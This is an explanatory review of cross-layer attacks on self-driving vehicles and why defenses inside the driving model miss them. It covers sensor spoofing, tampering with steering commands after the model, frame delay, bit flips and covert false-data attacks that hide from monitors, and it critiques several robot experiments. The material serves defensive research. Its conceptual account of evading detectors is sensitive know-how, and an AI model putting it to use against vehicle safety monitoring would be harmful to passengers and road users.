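# Attacks on autonomous vehicles that defenses inside the driving model cannot detect

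## What are the layers of a self-driving vehicle, and where can each be attacked?

A self-driving, or autonomous, vehicle uses sensors and software to steer, brake and accelerate in place of a human driver. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings. Learned models use these recordings to estimate what is on the road, and other software chooses a path and controls the steering, brakes and motor. Some of these vehicles already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, a robotaxi company, reports more than 200 million autonomous miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

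Much of the research on attacking self-driving vehicles concerns their learned models. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model give a wrong output. A model-level defense uses only the model's inputs, internal values and outputs. But the model is only one part of the vehicle. An attacker can instead change the scene, feed a sensor false signals, send false messages over the vehicle's internal wiring or corrupt the computer that runs the model. Some of these attacks leave no sign in the model that a model-level defense could detect.

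A self-driving vehicle can be divided into layers: the scene, the sensors, perception, planning and control, the in-vehicle network, the actuators that move the wheels and brakes, and the underlying computing hardware.

### One camera frame, from the road to the wheels

When a cyclist is ahead of the car, light reflects off the cyclist, passes through a lens and lands on an image sensor, which turns it into a grid of numbers called a camera frame. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) describes small research vehicles whose camera delivers 30 frames a second at 640 by 480 pixels. The software discards the top half of each frame, keeps the road surface, and shrinks what remains to 224 by 224 pixels before the model runs. A defense that reads only the model's input therefore has no access to most of what the camera recorded.

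A full-size vehicle processes each frame in more steps. Autoware's *Architecture 1.0*, which documents an open-source driving system, describes the usual order. Perception starts with detection, in which a neural network draws a box around a cyclist and attaches a label and a confidence score. Tracking links that box to boxes from earlier frames to estimate the cyclist's speed and heading, and prediction extends the path into the next few seconds. Meanwhile, localization estimates the car's own position from satellite positioning, motion sensors and a map. Planning uses all of this to produce a trajectory, which might slow the car and move it slightly to the left. Control then computes the steering angle and acceleration needed to follow that trajectory.

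Most full-size vehicles use other sensors as well as cameras. Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings or of the vehicle's position. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on perception, distinguishes two types of fusion. Early fusion merges raw sensor data before the network processes it, while late fusion matches each sensor's finished detections against those of the others.

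The command then leaves the driving software. Autoware's *vehicle interface* converts it into messages in the vehicle's own format, commonly sent over a CAN bus (Controller Area Network, the shared wiring and protocol that a vehicle's small computers use to exchange messages). Some vehicles accept only pedal and steering inputs, so Autoware looks up the pedal position that gives the desired acceleration at the current speed. The vehicle's small computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), carry out the steering and braking. The car moves, and the next frame shows the road from a slightly different place. The vehicle also reports its status back to the driving software. These reports matter for detection because they carry evidence of what the car did, not only what the software commanded.

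Each module treats the previous module's output as correct, as Khan and colleagues point out, so an error near the start of the chain can reach the brakes. A correct output that arrives late can also put the vehicle in the wrong place. On Nguyen and colleagues' vehicles, the model has 33 milliseconds to process a frame, and the whole path from camera to motor has to take less than 100 milliseconds for the steering to stay stable.

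All of this depends on an ordinary computer. It has processors, usually including a graphics chip for the neural networks, and memory that holds the camera frame, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the intermediate results and the outgoing command. Software called middleware passes messages between the programs and schedules their work. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the familiar sense-plan-act diagram of a robot hides important parts of what an attacker can reach, and it draws the computing environment as a separate component.

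### Modular and end-to-end designs

The chain above is modular. Engineers define each stage separately, and each stage outputs its result in a form that other software can read. Autoware still uses this design by default.

End-to-end models merge several of the stages. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an end-to-end system as one that learns the whole path from driving inputs to driving outputs, with the final driving behavior as the training target. Early versions went straight from camera pixels to a steering angle. Most recent ones keep some internal structure, such as a map of occupied space or a list of objects, but train it to improve the plan. The most fully merged design is a single neural network, which Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* describes as one step of its roadmap. It has no separate traffic-light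 or lane detector, and a decoder turns its internal features directly into one trajectory, which an ordinary controller then follows. The controller, the vehicle's communication network, the actuators and the hardware remain outside even this model, so merging the stages does not hinder an attacker who can reach them.

Companies differ on how much of the driving task to give a single end-to-end model. Tesla scrapped its modular code for an end-to-end design, and the British company Wayve trains one model for the entire driving task, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. NVIDIA sells a system that runs an end-to-end model beside a separate, safety-certified perception and planning stack. Waymo is somewhere in between. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard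 software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warns against relying on a single end-to-end system because "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". His engineering point holds even though Waymo has a commercial interest in criticizing its competitors' designs.

In a modular vehicle, a monitoring program can compare the camera's objects with the lidar's, or the plan with the list of objects. In a single merged network, those lists exist only as unlabeled internal feature values, which Autoware gives as a reason such networks are hard to debug and validate. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training the whole model together but having it also output objects and road elements in readable form, which help a separate onboard layer check each proposed trajectory. Waymo calls that layer independent, but also says the driving model generates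 signals for the check, so the two are probably not independent in every respect. If the same false picture of the road reached both, a trajectory that fitted it could pass the check.

### Where an attacker can act

The roadside is the easiest place to attack from. An attacker can alter a sign, mark the pavement or set down an object without touching the vehicle. The sensors work properly and record what is there. Curran and colleagues call these attacks indirect. Khan and colleagues rate physical manipulation of the surroundings as the more accessible and scalable kind of threat, partly because many attacks on cameras need no knowledge of the model's internals.

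An attacker can spoof a sensor by sending it a false physical signal that causes a false reading. The signal can be laser light for a lidar, radio waves for a radar or satellite receiver, or sound for a motion sensor. Laser attacks need a line of sight, and sound attacks are unreliable outside a laboratory because the source must be close and carefully aimed. Most published attacks on lidar and radar also assume that the attacker knows the victim's perception software in detail.

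Most research on attacking perception targets these two places. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues surveyed, 41 alter the input to the system. That figure is weak evidence of what real attackers would prefer, because the survey deliberately excluded the in-vehicle network and the hardware.

The remaining attacks require access to the vehicle's internal systems. An attacker who can run code on one ECU, or send messages from it, can reach other ECUs over the shared bus without involving the driving model. An attacker who controls the onboard software can do more. Nguyen and colleagues assume an attacker who has already broken in, knows the model completely, and can rewrite or delay data anywhere between the camera and the motors. They identify four places to interfere: the scene in front of the camera, the image before it reaches the model, the steering value after it leaves the model,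 and the data path, where delay alone causes the damage. This assumption grants the attacker a lot, but they state that they are studying what happens after a compromise, not how one occurs.

Influence over memory is the deepest of these. A bit flip, which changes the value of a stored or computed binary digit, can alter a model's weights or an outgoing command. To flip bits deliberately, an attacker usually has to run a program on the same machine or physically disturb the chip. Ordinary hardware faults also flip bits, so a detected flip does not necessarily indicate an attack.

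Some attacks happen before the car is on the road. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes poisoning, in which someone with access to the training data adds examples that make the trained model misbehave when a chosen trigger appears.

### Two senses of "cross-layer"

The term "cross-layer attack" has two meanings. In the first, the attack enters at one layer and does its harm at another. For example, a false object introduced at the lidar sensor can make the car brake for nothing. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers, describe the conditions such an attack must meet to succeed. The false object has to outweigh the camera's evidence of an empty road, persist over several frames, and appear close enough to the car's path to force a reaction. At each of these points,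 a defender could compare two pieces of evidence and find that they disagree.

An attack can also act on several layers at once. Zhang and colleagues describe a published attack that combines sound with a printed patch. The sound disturbs the camera's stabilizer, at the sensor layer, while the patch sits in the scene. Detection works normally with the patch alone but fails when the sound is added, so anyone who tested only the patch would judge it harmless.

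Read loosely, the first sense covers almost every attack that moves a car, since the harm nearly always occurs at the wheels. It is more useful to ask whether the layer where the attack entered holds enough evidence to reveal it. If it doesn't, the alternative is cross-layer detection, which compares evidence from two or more layers. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) has a separate row in its table of threats for corruption that cascades from layer to layer, and lists consistency checks across layers among the remedies for it.

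### Grades of test

Published attacks differ greatly in how much of a vehicle the researchers had to work with and in what counts as success. Curran and colleagues complain that some papers settle for a misclassified image and others for getting past a popular defense, while few establish whether the vehicle would then do anything dangerous. Each result therefore needs a label for the kind of test that produced it.

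| Grade | What is real | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline data | Recorded sensor data | Whether an altered input changes the model's output, cheaply and over many scenes | What the vehicle would do next |
| Simulation | The driving software, or part of it | Whether an error survives tracking and planning and ends in a crash; rare and dangerous cases | Whether a real sensor would record the attack as the simulator assumes |
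| Hardware-in-the-loop | The onboard computer, driving a simulated vehicle | Timing, computing load and hardware errors while the vehicle responds | Effects of real light, weather and mechanics |
| Small robot vehicle | Camera, computer, motors and motion | A complete physical loop, from attack to movement | Behavior at road speed, or with a full car's sensors and network |
| Component bench | One part, such as a lidar, an ECU or a memory chip | Whether someone can deceive that part or make it fail | Whether the rest of the vehicle would absorb the error |
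| Full-size car | The whole vehicle | Whether the attack moves an actual car | How it would fare in other traffic or on other models |

It matters a great deal whether a test is closed-loop, meaning that the system's outputs move the vehicle and so change its next inputs. Replaying a recording is not closed-loop, because the recorded traffic does not react when the car under test brakes or swerves. Waymo therefore considers replay insufficient for rare and fast-changing situations. Similarly, Guan and colleagues note that scores based only on how closely a planned path matches a recorded one often fail to reflect collisions or whether a system can recover from its own mistakes.

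Few of the many papers on these attacks provide closed-loop evidence. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues searched for studies that follow an attack through to a failure of the vehicle, and kept 21 of the 9,748 results after filtering by venue and relevance. Most of the studies that Khan and colleagues surveyed used only datasets or simulators because of cost, safety and equipment constraints. Khan and colleagues call for more testing on tracks and with hardware in the loop.

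The grades are not ranked from worst to best. A bench test on a current lidar gives better evidence about that lidar than any simulation could, but it does not test the planner. Nguyen and colleagues tested small physical vehicles in a closed loop, but these were easy targets because they traveled at one to two meters a second with a single camera, no sensor fusion, clear lane markings, controlled lighting and no defenses.

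Tests of attacks most often leave out sensor fusion. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, researchers had tested only 4 against a system that fuses sensors. Tests on simplified software can also mislead. One published attack relies on small errors in a parked car's perceived position leading the system to predict that the car is about to move. Apollo, the open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, does not run prediction on stationary objects, so the errors would not cause that false prediction in Apollo.

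## Why can a defense inside the model miss an attack?

Most model-level defenses come from research on image recognition in general. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, reviewed 237 papers. Of the 115 about defenses, 82 concern computer vision in general and 33 concern autonomous systems. Published success rates therefore mostly come from tests on models that label photographs, and they are weak evidence of how a defense would perform in a car.

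### What each defense observes

In adversarial training, developers generate adversarial examples while training the model and teach it to classify them correctly. The protection lies in the model's weights, so nothing extra runs while the car drives and nothing raises an alarm. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects results for 186 such models published up to 2024. The most robust model on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, labels 93.6% of clean images correctly, but only 75.28% when an attacker can change every color value by up to 8 steps out of 255. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the average robust model labels 46.69% correctly under attack, even though the attacker can change values only half as much. These models are also about 8.5 percentage points less accurate on clean ImageNet images than ordinary models of the same architecture. That is a serious drawback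 for a car, because nearly all the images it processes are clean.

Input filtering cleans the image before the model receives it. A filter might compress the picture, smooth it, or use a generative model to redraw it as a more typical photograph. All of these methods rely on the attack looking like noise. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three filters on recorded driving scenes with a model that maps road boundaries from camera images. The filters recovered 54–81% of the boundary detections that pixel noise had suppressed, but only 19–36% when the attack instead looked like plausible shadows or wet patches on the road.

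Certified robustness provides a mathematical proof that a stated kind of change, such as a patch of limited size, could not have altered the model's answer. One common method runs the model on copies of the image, each with a different part masked, and uses enough masks that at least one would completely hide any patch of the assumed size. If the model's answers on these copies agree in the required way, the answer cannot depend on a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended this to images that an attacker has already patched. It reached 35.1% certified accuracy on such ImageNet images with a 16-pixel patch, a test on which the previous best method failed completely. The proof holds only if the image contains at most one patch, no larger than the assumed size. It also guarantees only the label that the model would have given the clean image, and that label could be wrong.

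Certified detection gives a weaker guarantee, that every harmful patched version of a certified image will trigger a warning. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier certified detection methods could not certify images that the model misclassified, or images whose masked copies received different labels.

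Other detectors leave the model unchanged and look for signs of tampering in its inputs or its activations, the internal values it computes while producing an answer. *GraphRectify* (2026) describes older designs that measure how far an image's activations are from those typical of its class. Such detectors often look reliable until they face an adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and adjusts the attack to it.

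In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second model, a verifier, to judge how well an image supports the first model's answer. They trained it on attacks aimed at the verifier itself, then tested it and four older detectors, each against an attack designed for that detector. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the verifier caught 39–47% of attacks, while the older detectors caught between 0% and 2.4%. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the verifier caught 22–29%. These figures are for attacks that limit the change to each color value. When the attack instead limited the overall size of the change, the verifier's detection rate at 1% false alarms fell below 2% on two of the three image sets and rose to 47% on the third.

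Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, built a detector for end-to-end driving models that checks whether three overlapping camera views agree with each other and with the previous frame. They trained it to recognize three particular attacks and tested it in simulation. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks on such detectors exist but argue that these may require too much computation for a system running in real time. That argument is reasonable for attacks computed during the drive, but it does not apply to a pattern that someone computes in advance and leaves on the road.

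### The limit on any detector

Better training can improve all of these detectors, but only up to a limit set by what they observe, which might be a camera frame, a set of activations or a steering command. These observations follow one probability distribution in normal driving and another under attack. A detector is a rule for which observations raise an alarm.

The total variation distance measures how far apart the distributions of attacked and normal data are. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) defines it as the largest difference, over all sets of possible observations, between the probability that attacked data fall in a set and the probability that normal data do. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

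The observations that trigger an alarm form one of those sets. The probability that attacked data fall in it is the detection rate, and the probability that normal data do is the false alarm rate. It follows at once that:

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ total variation distance

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) gives this bound for programs that monitor other programs, and *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies it to detectors of AI-written text. The bound does not depend on how the detector works, so a larger network or more training data cannot get around it. The best possible test reaches the bound, with a miss rate and a false alarm rate that add up to exactly one minus the distance. *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024) uses this standard result.

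If an attacker changes the steering command after it leaves the model, the camera frame is still genuine, the activations are still normal for that frame, and the model's output is still correct. The data available to a detector inside the model therefore has the same distribution with or without the attack. A detector set to a 1% false alarm rate will catch 1% of these attacks, the same as if it raised alarms at random.

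This is strictly true only until the wheels follow the false command. The camera then records the car drifting out of position, and the model begins to steer back. A detector that tracked many frames could pick up some trace of the drift, but wind or a sloping road also makes a car drift.

A detector can instead compare the command the model issued with the command the steering system executed. In normal driving, the two differ slightly because of delay and measurement error. Suppose these differences follow a normal distribution centered on zero, and tampering shifts the average by five standard deviations without changing the spread. An alarm threshold at three standard deviations produces false alarms in about 0.13% of comparisons. Under attack, this threshold is two standard deviations below the new average, so the detector catches about 97.7% of the tampered commands. The total variation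 distance, which is the largest possible gap between the detection rate and the false alarm rate, is about 0.988. A threshold halfway between the two averages achieves this gap, with 99.4% detection and 0.6% false alarms.

The result depends heavily on the size of the shift. If tampering moves the average by only one standard deviation, the distance is about 0.38, and the threshold of three standard deviations catches 2.3% of tampered commands. Collecting more observations helps in that case, but it would not help if the distance were zero. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* cites a result that the number of independent samples needed for reliable detection grows with one over the square of the distance, so halving the distance requires about four times as many samples.

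### When another signal helps

The executed command made detection possible in this example. In principle, an additional signal can never hurt, because a detector can always ignore it. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) gives the general rule that processing data cannot increase the total variation distance between two distributions. Discarding a signal is one way of processing data, so the distance with both signals is at least as large as the distance with one, and the best achievable detection is at least as good.

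Adding checks can still make an actual detector worse, because it can raise the false alarm rate. If two independent checks each have a 1% false alarm rate and either can trigger an alarm, the combined rate is almost 2%. Cao and colleagues found a much larger effect in experiments where AI agents wrote programs to play the arcade game Seaquest, along with checks to detect when a program had stopped working. The checks missed 52% of failures. Adding relevant relationships between recorded variables cut the misses to 3.7%, while adding irrelevant ones left them at 50%. But when the researchers asked an agent for a separate monitor with broad coverage, the monitors it wrote missed no failures and raised false alarms in 99.75% of normal episodes.

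A signal does not help detect an attack if the attacker can set it to a value that would normally occur with the rest of the evidence. In the steering example, an attacker might also falsify the report of the executed command so that it matches the command the model issued. The difference between the issued and reported commands then stays within its normal variation, and the detector that caught 97.7% of tampered commands catches 0.13%.

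Control theorists described this situation well before learned driving models were common. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) analyzes covert attacks, in which false measurements cancel the visible effects of interference with the physical system. It assumes that the attacker knows the system completely and that the system obeys linear equations. Under those assumptions, a monitor that checks the measurements at each moment separately cannot detect any attack on the system's motion. A monitor that also uses a model of how the system moves over time is much harder to evade. Injecting its own test signals does not help the monitor any further against an attacker this strong.

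*Perfectly Undetectable Reflection and Scaling False Data Injection Attacks via Affine Transformation* (2024) extends the idea to a two-wheeled mobile robot under remote control. The attacker alters both the commands sent to the robot and the measurements it returns, so the operator's data show the expected motion while the robot moves differently. A second sensor that the attacker could not reach would reveal the attack, so engineers choosing a signal to add have to consider who can alter it as well as what it measures.

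### Four blind spots

**False but plausible data** reach the model when an attacker deceives a sensor or adds something to the scene that could really be there. Nguyen and colleagues projected false lane lines onto the floor in front of a small vehicle, and its model processed them correctly, as it would real ones. These attacks are hard to detect because a genuine scene could produce nearly the same data. Wang and colleagues found that the shadows and road textures behind their attacks also caused failures in ordinary, unaltered driving footage. Attacked data can be very close to normal data in such cases, but the two are rarely identical, and a crude forgery may differ enough for a detector to catch it.

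**Changes after the output**, as in the steering example, can silently alter how the vehicle moves, Tsai and colleagues warn. Adversarial training and certificates do not help either, because the model's output was correct before the attack changed it.

**Lost or late data** can leave every frame genuine. A late frame shows a real road, but not where the car is now, and a detector that scores frames one at a time cannot detect the delay. Monitoring the steering may not help either, because delayed and dropped frames hardly changed it on Nguyen and colleagues' slow vehicles. In *SoK: Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bulusu treats disturbed timing as a separate kind of fault from altered values, and notes that a controller proven stable at one sampling rate can lose that guarantee if another task on the computer runs longer than scheduled. Timestamps and processor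 load would reveal much of this, but a driving model does not normally receive them.

**Corrupted computation** occurs when a bit flip changes the model's weights or an intermediate result, making the output wrong even though the input is genuine. A detector that reads activations might detect a large disturbance, but a small error can still produce a steering angle that would be reasonable on another stretch of road. The defenses also depend on the same hardware as the model. A certificate is a proof about the model its developers stored, so it doesn't cover the model that runs after the weights change. If the detector shares the faulty memory, its result may be wrong too.

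### Where model-level defenses remain the right tool

If a road sign has an adversarial patch on it, the camera records the patch accurately, the network carries the resulting command unchanged, and the wheels turn as commanded. A check that compares commanded with executed steering would therefore catch this attack only at its false alarm rate, 0.13% in the example above. To detect the attack, a defense has to examine the image, which contains the evidence.

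Other sensors can sometimes help. If the patch hides a solid object, lidar may still measure the object's shape. But Chi, Msahli and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World* that cameras capture color and texture, while lidar records spatial structure. The camera may therefore be the only sensor that can detect the color of a traffic light or the number on a speed sign.

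Adversarial training has an advantage in these cases because the limit on detectors does not apply to it. The model does not need to detect that someone has altered the sign as long as it reads the sign correctly. A detector alongside the model can also run quickly. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's system, which runs both the original model and the verifier, took between 0.36 and 1.4 milliseconds per image, although the images were small and the system was not running on a vehicle's computer.

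## What happened when one vehicle was attacked at several layers?

Researchers can find out which signals reveal which attacks by attacking one vehicle in several places and taking the same measurements each time, but few have done this. Nguyen and colleagues at Cal Poly Pomona published what is probably the broadest such comparison in March 2026. They ran five classes of attack on small robot vehicles that follow a marked track.

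### Eight attacks on one robot

The vehicles steer with ResNet-18, a fairly small image-recognition network. The researchers changed its last layer to output the two coordinates of a point on the road to aim for. A simple controller turns the horizontal coordinate into a steering command. The researchers used two types of vehicle, but all the main results come from the Yahboom X3, which has special wheels that also let it move sideways.

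Each run lasted 13 seconds, with 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds under attack. The researchers ran each configuration ten times and measured steering deviation, the time the computer took to process each frame, and the number of frames it processed per second. Steering deviation is the absolute difference between the steering value in a frame and the average steering value from a separate run without an attack, on the software's own scale rather than in degrees. For the other two measurements, the baseline was the first 5 seconds of the same run.

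The five classes of attack produced eight configurations. Two attacks altered the image's pixels just before the model processed them. Both used the model's gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would change the output. One altered the pixels in a single step, while the iterative attack refined the changes over many steps. Three "man-in-the-middle" configurations altered data as it moved through the software, by adding noise to the frame, swapping the frame for a synthetic road image, or replacing the model's steering output. Two denial-of-service configurations delayed or dropped frames. The last attack projected false lane lines onto the floor.

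| Attack | Steering deviation | Change in processing time | Fall in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 ± 0.012 | – | – |
| Replaced steering output | 0.723 ± 0.708 | +2.1 ± 0.8% | 0.3 ± 0.6% |
| Projected lane lines | 0.274 ± 0.125 | −6.5 ± 3.2% | −4.0 ± 2.8% (a slight rise) |
| Noise in the frame | 0.196 ± 0.048 | +8.4 ± 3.1% | 1.2 ± 0.9% |
| Synthetic frame | 0.342 ± 0.072 | +9.0 ± 6.6% | 0.8 ± 1.3% |
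| Single-step pixel attack | 0.272 ± 0.113 | +23.8 ± 6.4% | 21.1 ± 7.0% |
| Iterative pixel attack | 0.419 ± 0.163 | +3,360 ± 267% | 68.5 ± 8.8% |
| Delayed frames | 0.067 ± 0.029 | +1,317 ± 1,984% | 75.4 ± 6.2% |
| Dropped frames | 0.083 ± 0.056 | +25.3 ± 32.6% | 74.8 ± 3.1% |

The figures are means and standard deviations across trials. Replacing the steering output had the largest effect on steering and added 2.1% to the processing time, since overwriting a number takes almost no computation. The projected lane lines changed the steering by 0.27 without adding computation, because the vehicle's computer was processing an ordinary image of a floor with lines on it.

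The iterative attack made processing take about 35 times as long and roughly doubled the program's memory use. The researchers had meant it as an attack on the model, but it also caused a denial of service by overwhelming the onboard processor.

Delaying or dropping frames cut the frame rate by about 75% but barely changed the steering, probably in large part because the vehicle was moving slowly. If the camera starts at 30 frames a second, a 75% cut leaves 7.5 frames a second, and a robot moving at 2 meters a second travels about 27 centimeters between frames. A car moving at 30 meters a second would travel 4 meters. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effects of frame loss at road speed, which other researchers have studied on automotive-type computers.

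### What the patterns suggest for a monitor

Nguyen and colleagues call these patterns fingerprints and propose using them to identify the type of attack and choose a response. If the steering shows a large, lasting bias while the timing stays normal, someone may be altering commands after they leave the model, so the controller should check each command against the model's raw output. If the frame rate collapses while the steering stays normal, the vehicle should discard old frames and give the control software priority on the processor. If the frame rate collapses, processing time surges, and the steering oscillates, the vehicle should stop the heavy computation and restart the perception program.

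Monitoring timing is worthwhile because a detector that examines frames one at a time misses delayed and dropped frames. A count of frames per second would show a 75% fall almost immediately. The count cannot distinguish an attack from an overheated processor or a badly scheduled program, but a vehicle driving on old images needs to respond whatever the cause.

Steering deviation is much harder to use. The researchers could calculate it because they had an unattacked run on the same track, but a car on an unfamiliar road has no such run to compare against. A real bend also produces strong steering with normal timing, just as the projected lane lines did. For that attack, the researchers suggest comparing the camera with lidar or radar, checking for unexpected shapes over several frames, and using known landmarks. These checks need data beyond the three measurements, and the robot's single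 camera could not have supplied all of it.

The fingerprints also distinguish groups of attacks better than individual ones. Added noise, synthetic frames and projected lines moved the steering by overlapping amounts, and their average processing times differed by no more than about 16 percentage points. The two denial-of-service attacks had almost the same effect on frame rate. Replacing the output is the only attack in the results whose steering effect the article does not mark as statistically significant, even though it is supposed to have the clearest effect on steering. The resulting bias must have varied widely between trials, because its standard deviation is nearly as large as its mean, although the article describes it as steady.

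### How well the fingerprints hold up

The researchers did not train or test a detector, because they wanted to measure the attacks in isolation. Their claim that the fingerprints are separable therefore rests on averages over runs they had already labeled. A working detector has to judge a single new run without knowing whether there is an attack, and without raising too many false alarms. The false alarm rate cannot be calculated from the results, because they do not show how much processing time and frame rate vary in normal driving. The design included sham attacks, which followed the attack procedure without altering anything. Those runs would have helped here, but the results table has no row for them.

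A more basic problem with the computing fingerprint is that an attack prepared in advance would not leave it, whatever the attack did to the model. Processing time surged because the researchers calculated the iterative attack on the vehicle while it was driving. It did not rise with the projected lane lines, whose pattern was ready before the run. The fingerprint also depends on the computer. The Yahboom's faster graphics chip reduced the iterative attack's overhead by 27% compared with the other vehicle, a JetRacer.

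The researchers imitated a denial-of-service attack on the network by delaying and discarding frames inside the vehicle's own software, so the 75% fall partly reflects how severely they did this. A milder attack would leave a fainter fingerprint. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know whether the fingerprints would still appear with an adaptive attacker, or with one who works slowly and makes small changes.

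It is also unclear whether the iterative attack, as the researchers configured it, did more than random noise would have done. The attack adds random noise to the image and then uses the gradients to adjust it. With the settings in the article, all the adjustments together can change a pixel value by at most a tenth of the limit on the starting noise. They could still matter, because small changes that all push the output in the same direction can have more effect than larger random ones. The researchers report no test of the same starting noise without the adjustments, which they would have needed to find out. Their separate noise attack moved the steering less than half as far, but its noise may not have been equally strong. Lag probably does not explain the difference, since the denial-of-service attacks slowed the frame rate even more and had little effect on steering. An excerpt from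 the experiment's logs also lists a limit less than a third of the one in the text, which adds to the uncertainty.

Some of the statistics are also inconsistent. The article reports the delay attack's rise in processing time as highly significant, yet gives a 95% confidence interval from −1,104% to 3,738%, which includes zero. It also reports that the iterative attack failed to converge in 3.2% of trials, which is impossible with ten trials. The large effects, such as the 35-fold rise in processing time, do not depend on these details, but the smaller differences between attacks need replication.

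The robot's low speed, single camera and lack of defenses further limit the results. Above 3 meters a second, normal driving became so unsteady that attacks were harder to distinguish, and the fingerprints changed in dim light. The researchers did not measure the robot's actual path, or whether it left its lane or hit anything.

The attacker is assumed to have access to the vehicle's software, and the timing data came from software timers on the same computer. An attacker who can rewrite a steering command there may also be able to rewrite the timing data that a monitor would use. A monitor would be more trustworthy on a separate computer with its own clock, but the study did not test this.

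### Other vehicles attacked at more than one layer

Only a few other experiments have attacked one physical vehicle at more than one layer, and none of those described here is reported to have involved two simultaneous attacks. There are so few partly because of how researchers divide the subject. Khan and colleagues organize their survey of perception attacks by sensor. Zhang and colleagues trace sensor errors through to the wheels but leave out network attacks.

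Three of the experiments come from one group at the University of Greenwich. In *Performance evaluation of cyber-physical intrusion detection on a robotic vehicle*, Vuong, Loukas and Gan (2015) attacked a small remote-controlled robot in four ways. They flooded its network connection, injected false driving commands, and ran two pieces of malware, one that delayed network traffic and one that kept the processor busy. The robot had no learned driving model and sat on a stand with its wheels turning freely.

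They recorded four computing signals (incoming and outgoing network traffic, processor use and disk writes) and four physical ones (wheel speed, vibration, power and current). Unlike the Cal Poly Pomona group, they then trained a detector for each attack. They tested the detectors first on random samples from the same portion of the data as the training samples, then on a portion they had held back entirely.

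| Attack | Accuracy on same portion, all signals | Accuracy on held-back data, computing signals only | Accuracy on held-back data, all signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network flood | 99.84% | 90.47% | 66.70% |
| False commands | 99.53% | 72.80% | 81.99% |
| Network malware | 99.20% | 79.70% | 80.92% |
| Processor malware | 99.72% | 85.31% | 85.24% |

The detectors scored almost perfectly on the first test, which was the easier one. Its samples were picked at random from a continuous recording, so most had a near-identical neighbor in the training data, a fraction of a second earlier or later. On the held-back data, accuracy fell by between 14 and 33 percentage points. The Cal Poly Pomona fingerprints have not been tested in either way.

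The physical signals helped most against false commands, because conflicting orders made the robot jitter. They made the detector much worse against the network flood, where it missed 41% of attack samples instead of 7%. A detector trained on limited data can learn patterns in an extra signal that do not recur. The physical signals shortened the detection delay in six of nine attack episodes, but detection with all the signals still took between one and two seconds. A car moving at 30 meters a second travels 30 to 60 meters in that time.

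A detector for each known attack is of little use against a new one. Loukas, Vuong and colleagues (2017), in *Cloud-based cyber-physical intrusion detection for vehicles using Deep Learning*, trained a single detector on three of these attacks, using a similar robot and the same kinds of signal. Their neural network had a memory of earlier measurements, so it could learn how an attack unfolds over time. Its average accuracy was 86.9% on new recordings of the same three attacks, but 66.9% on the processor malware, which they had left out of the training data. That is only modestly better than always raising the alarm, which would have been right for the 57% of samples in that test that came from attacks.

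The third Greenwich experiment came closer to comparing a sensor attack with an attack on the in-vehicle network. In *Detecting cyber-physical threats in an autonomous robotic vehicle using Bayesian Networks*, Bezemskij, Loukas and colleagues built an autonomous robot with an internal CAN bus. They attacked it with a rogue device that replayed messages on the bus, false data sent over its wireless link, and magnetic interference that disturbed its compass. Their detector read 17 signals once a second and estimated whether the robot was operating normally, under cyberattack or under physical attack.

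The detector identified the cyberattacks about equally well with all 17 signals and with only the four that described computing and communication. It detected the compass attack less well without the physical signals, and slightly better with those signals alone than with all 17, perhaps because the others added noise. These results show that measurements from several layers can indicate where an attack began as well as whether one is happening. However, the researchers trained the detector on labeled examples of both kinds of attack and tested it on the remaining 30% of the same data set. Its performance might have dropped on new recordings, as happened in the 2015 experiment.

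Tsai and colleagues attacked two layers of another small vehicle, the QCar, which uses a learned model to detect objects. They blinded its depth camera with a laser and, separately, tampered with the files that hold the model and its settings. On data split almost evenly between normal driving and attack, their best detector for the blinding attack classified 83.8% of samples correctly, and about a fifth of its alarms were false. To detect tampering, they used a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. This caught every modification, within 0.03 seconds in one timed run.

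The difference in accuracy does not mean that hashes are better detectors in general. The hash check would have missed the laser attack, because blinding a camera leaves the model's files unchanged. The researchers did not report how the blinding detector responded to altered files or record a common set of measurements for both attacks. The experiment shows that one vehicle can run two specialized checks, but the researchers did not test whether comparing the evidence from both would reveal anything that each check misses alone.

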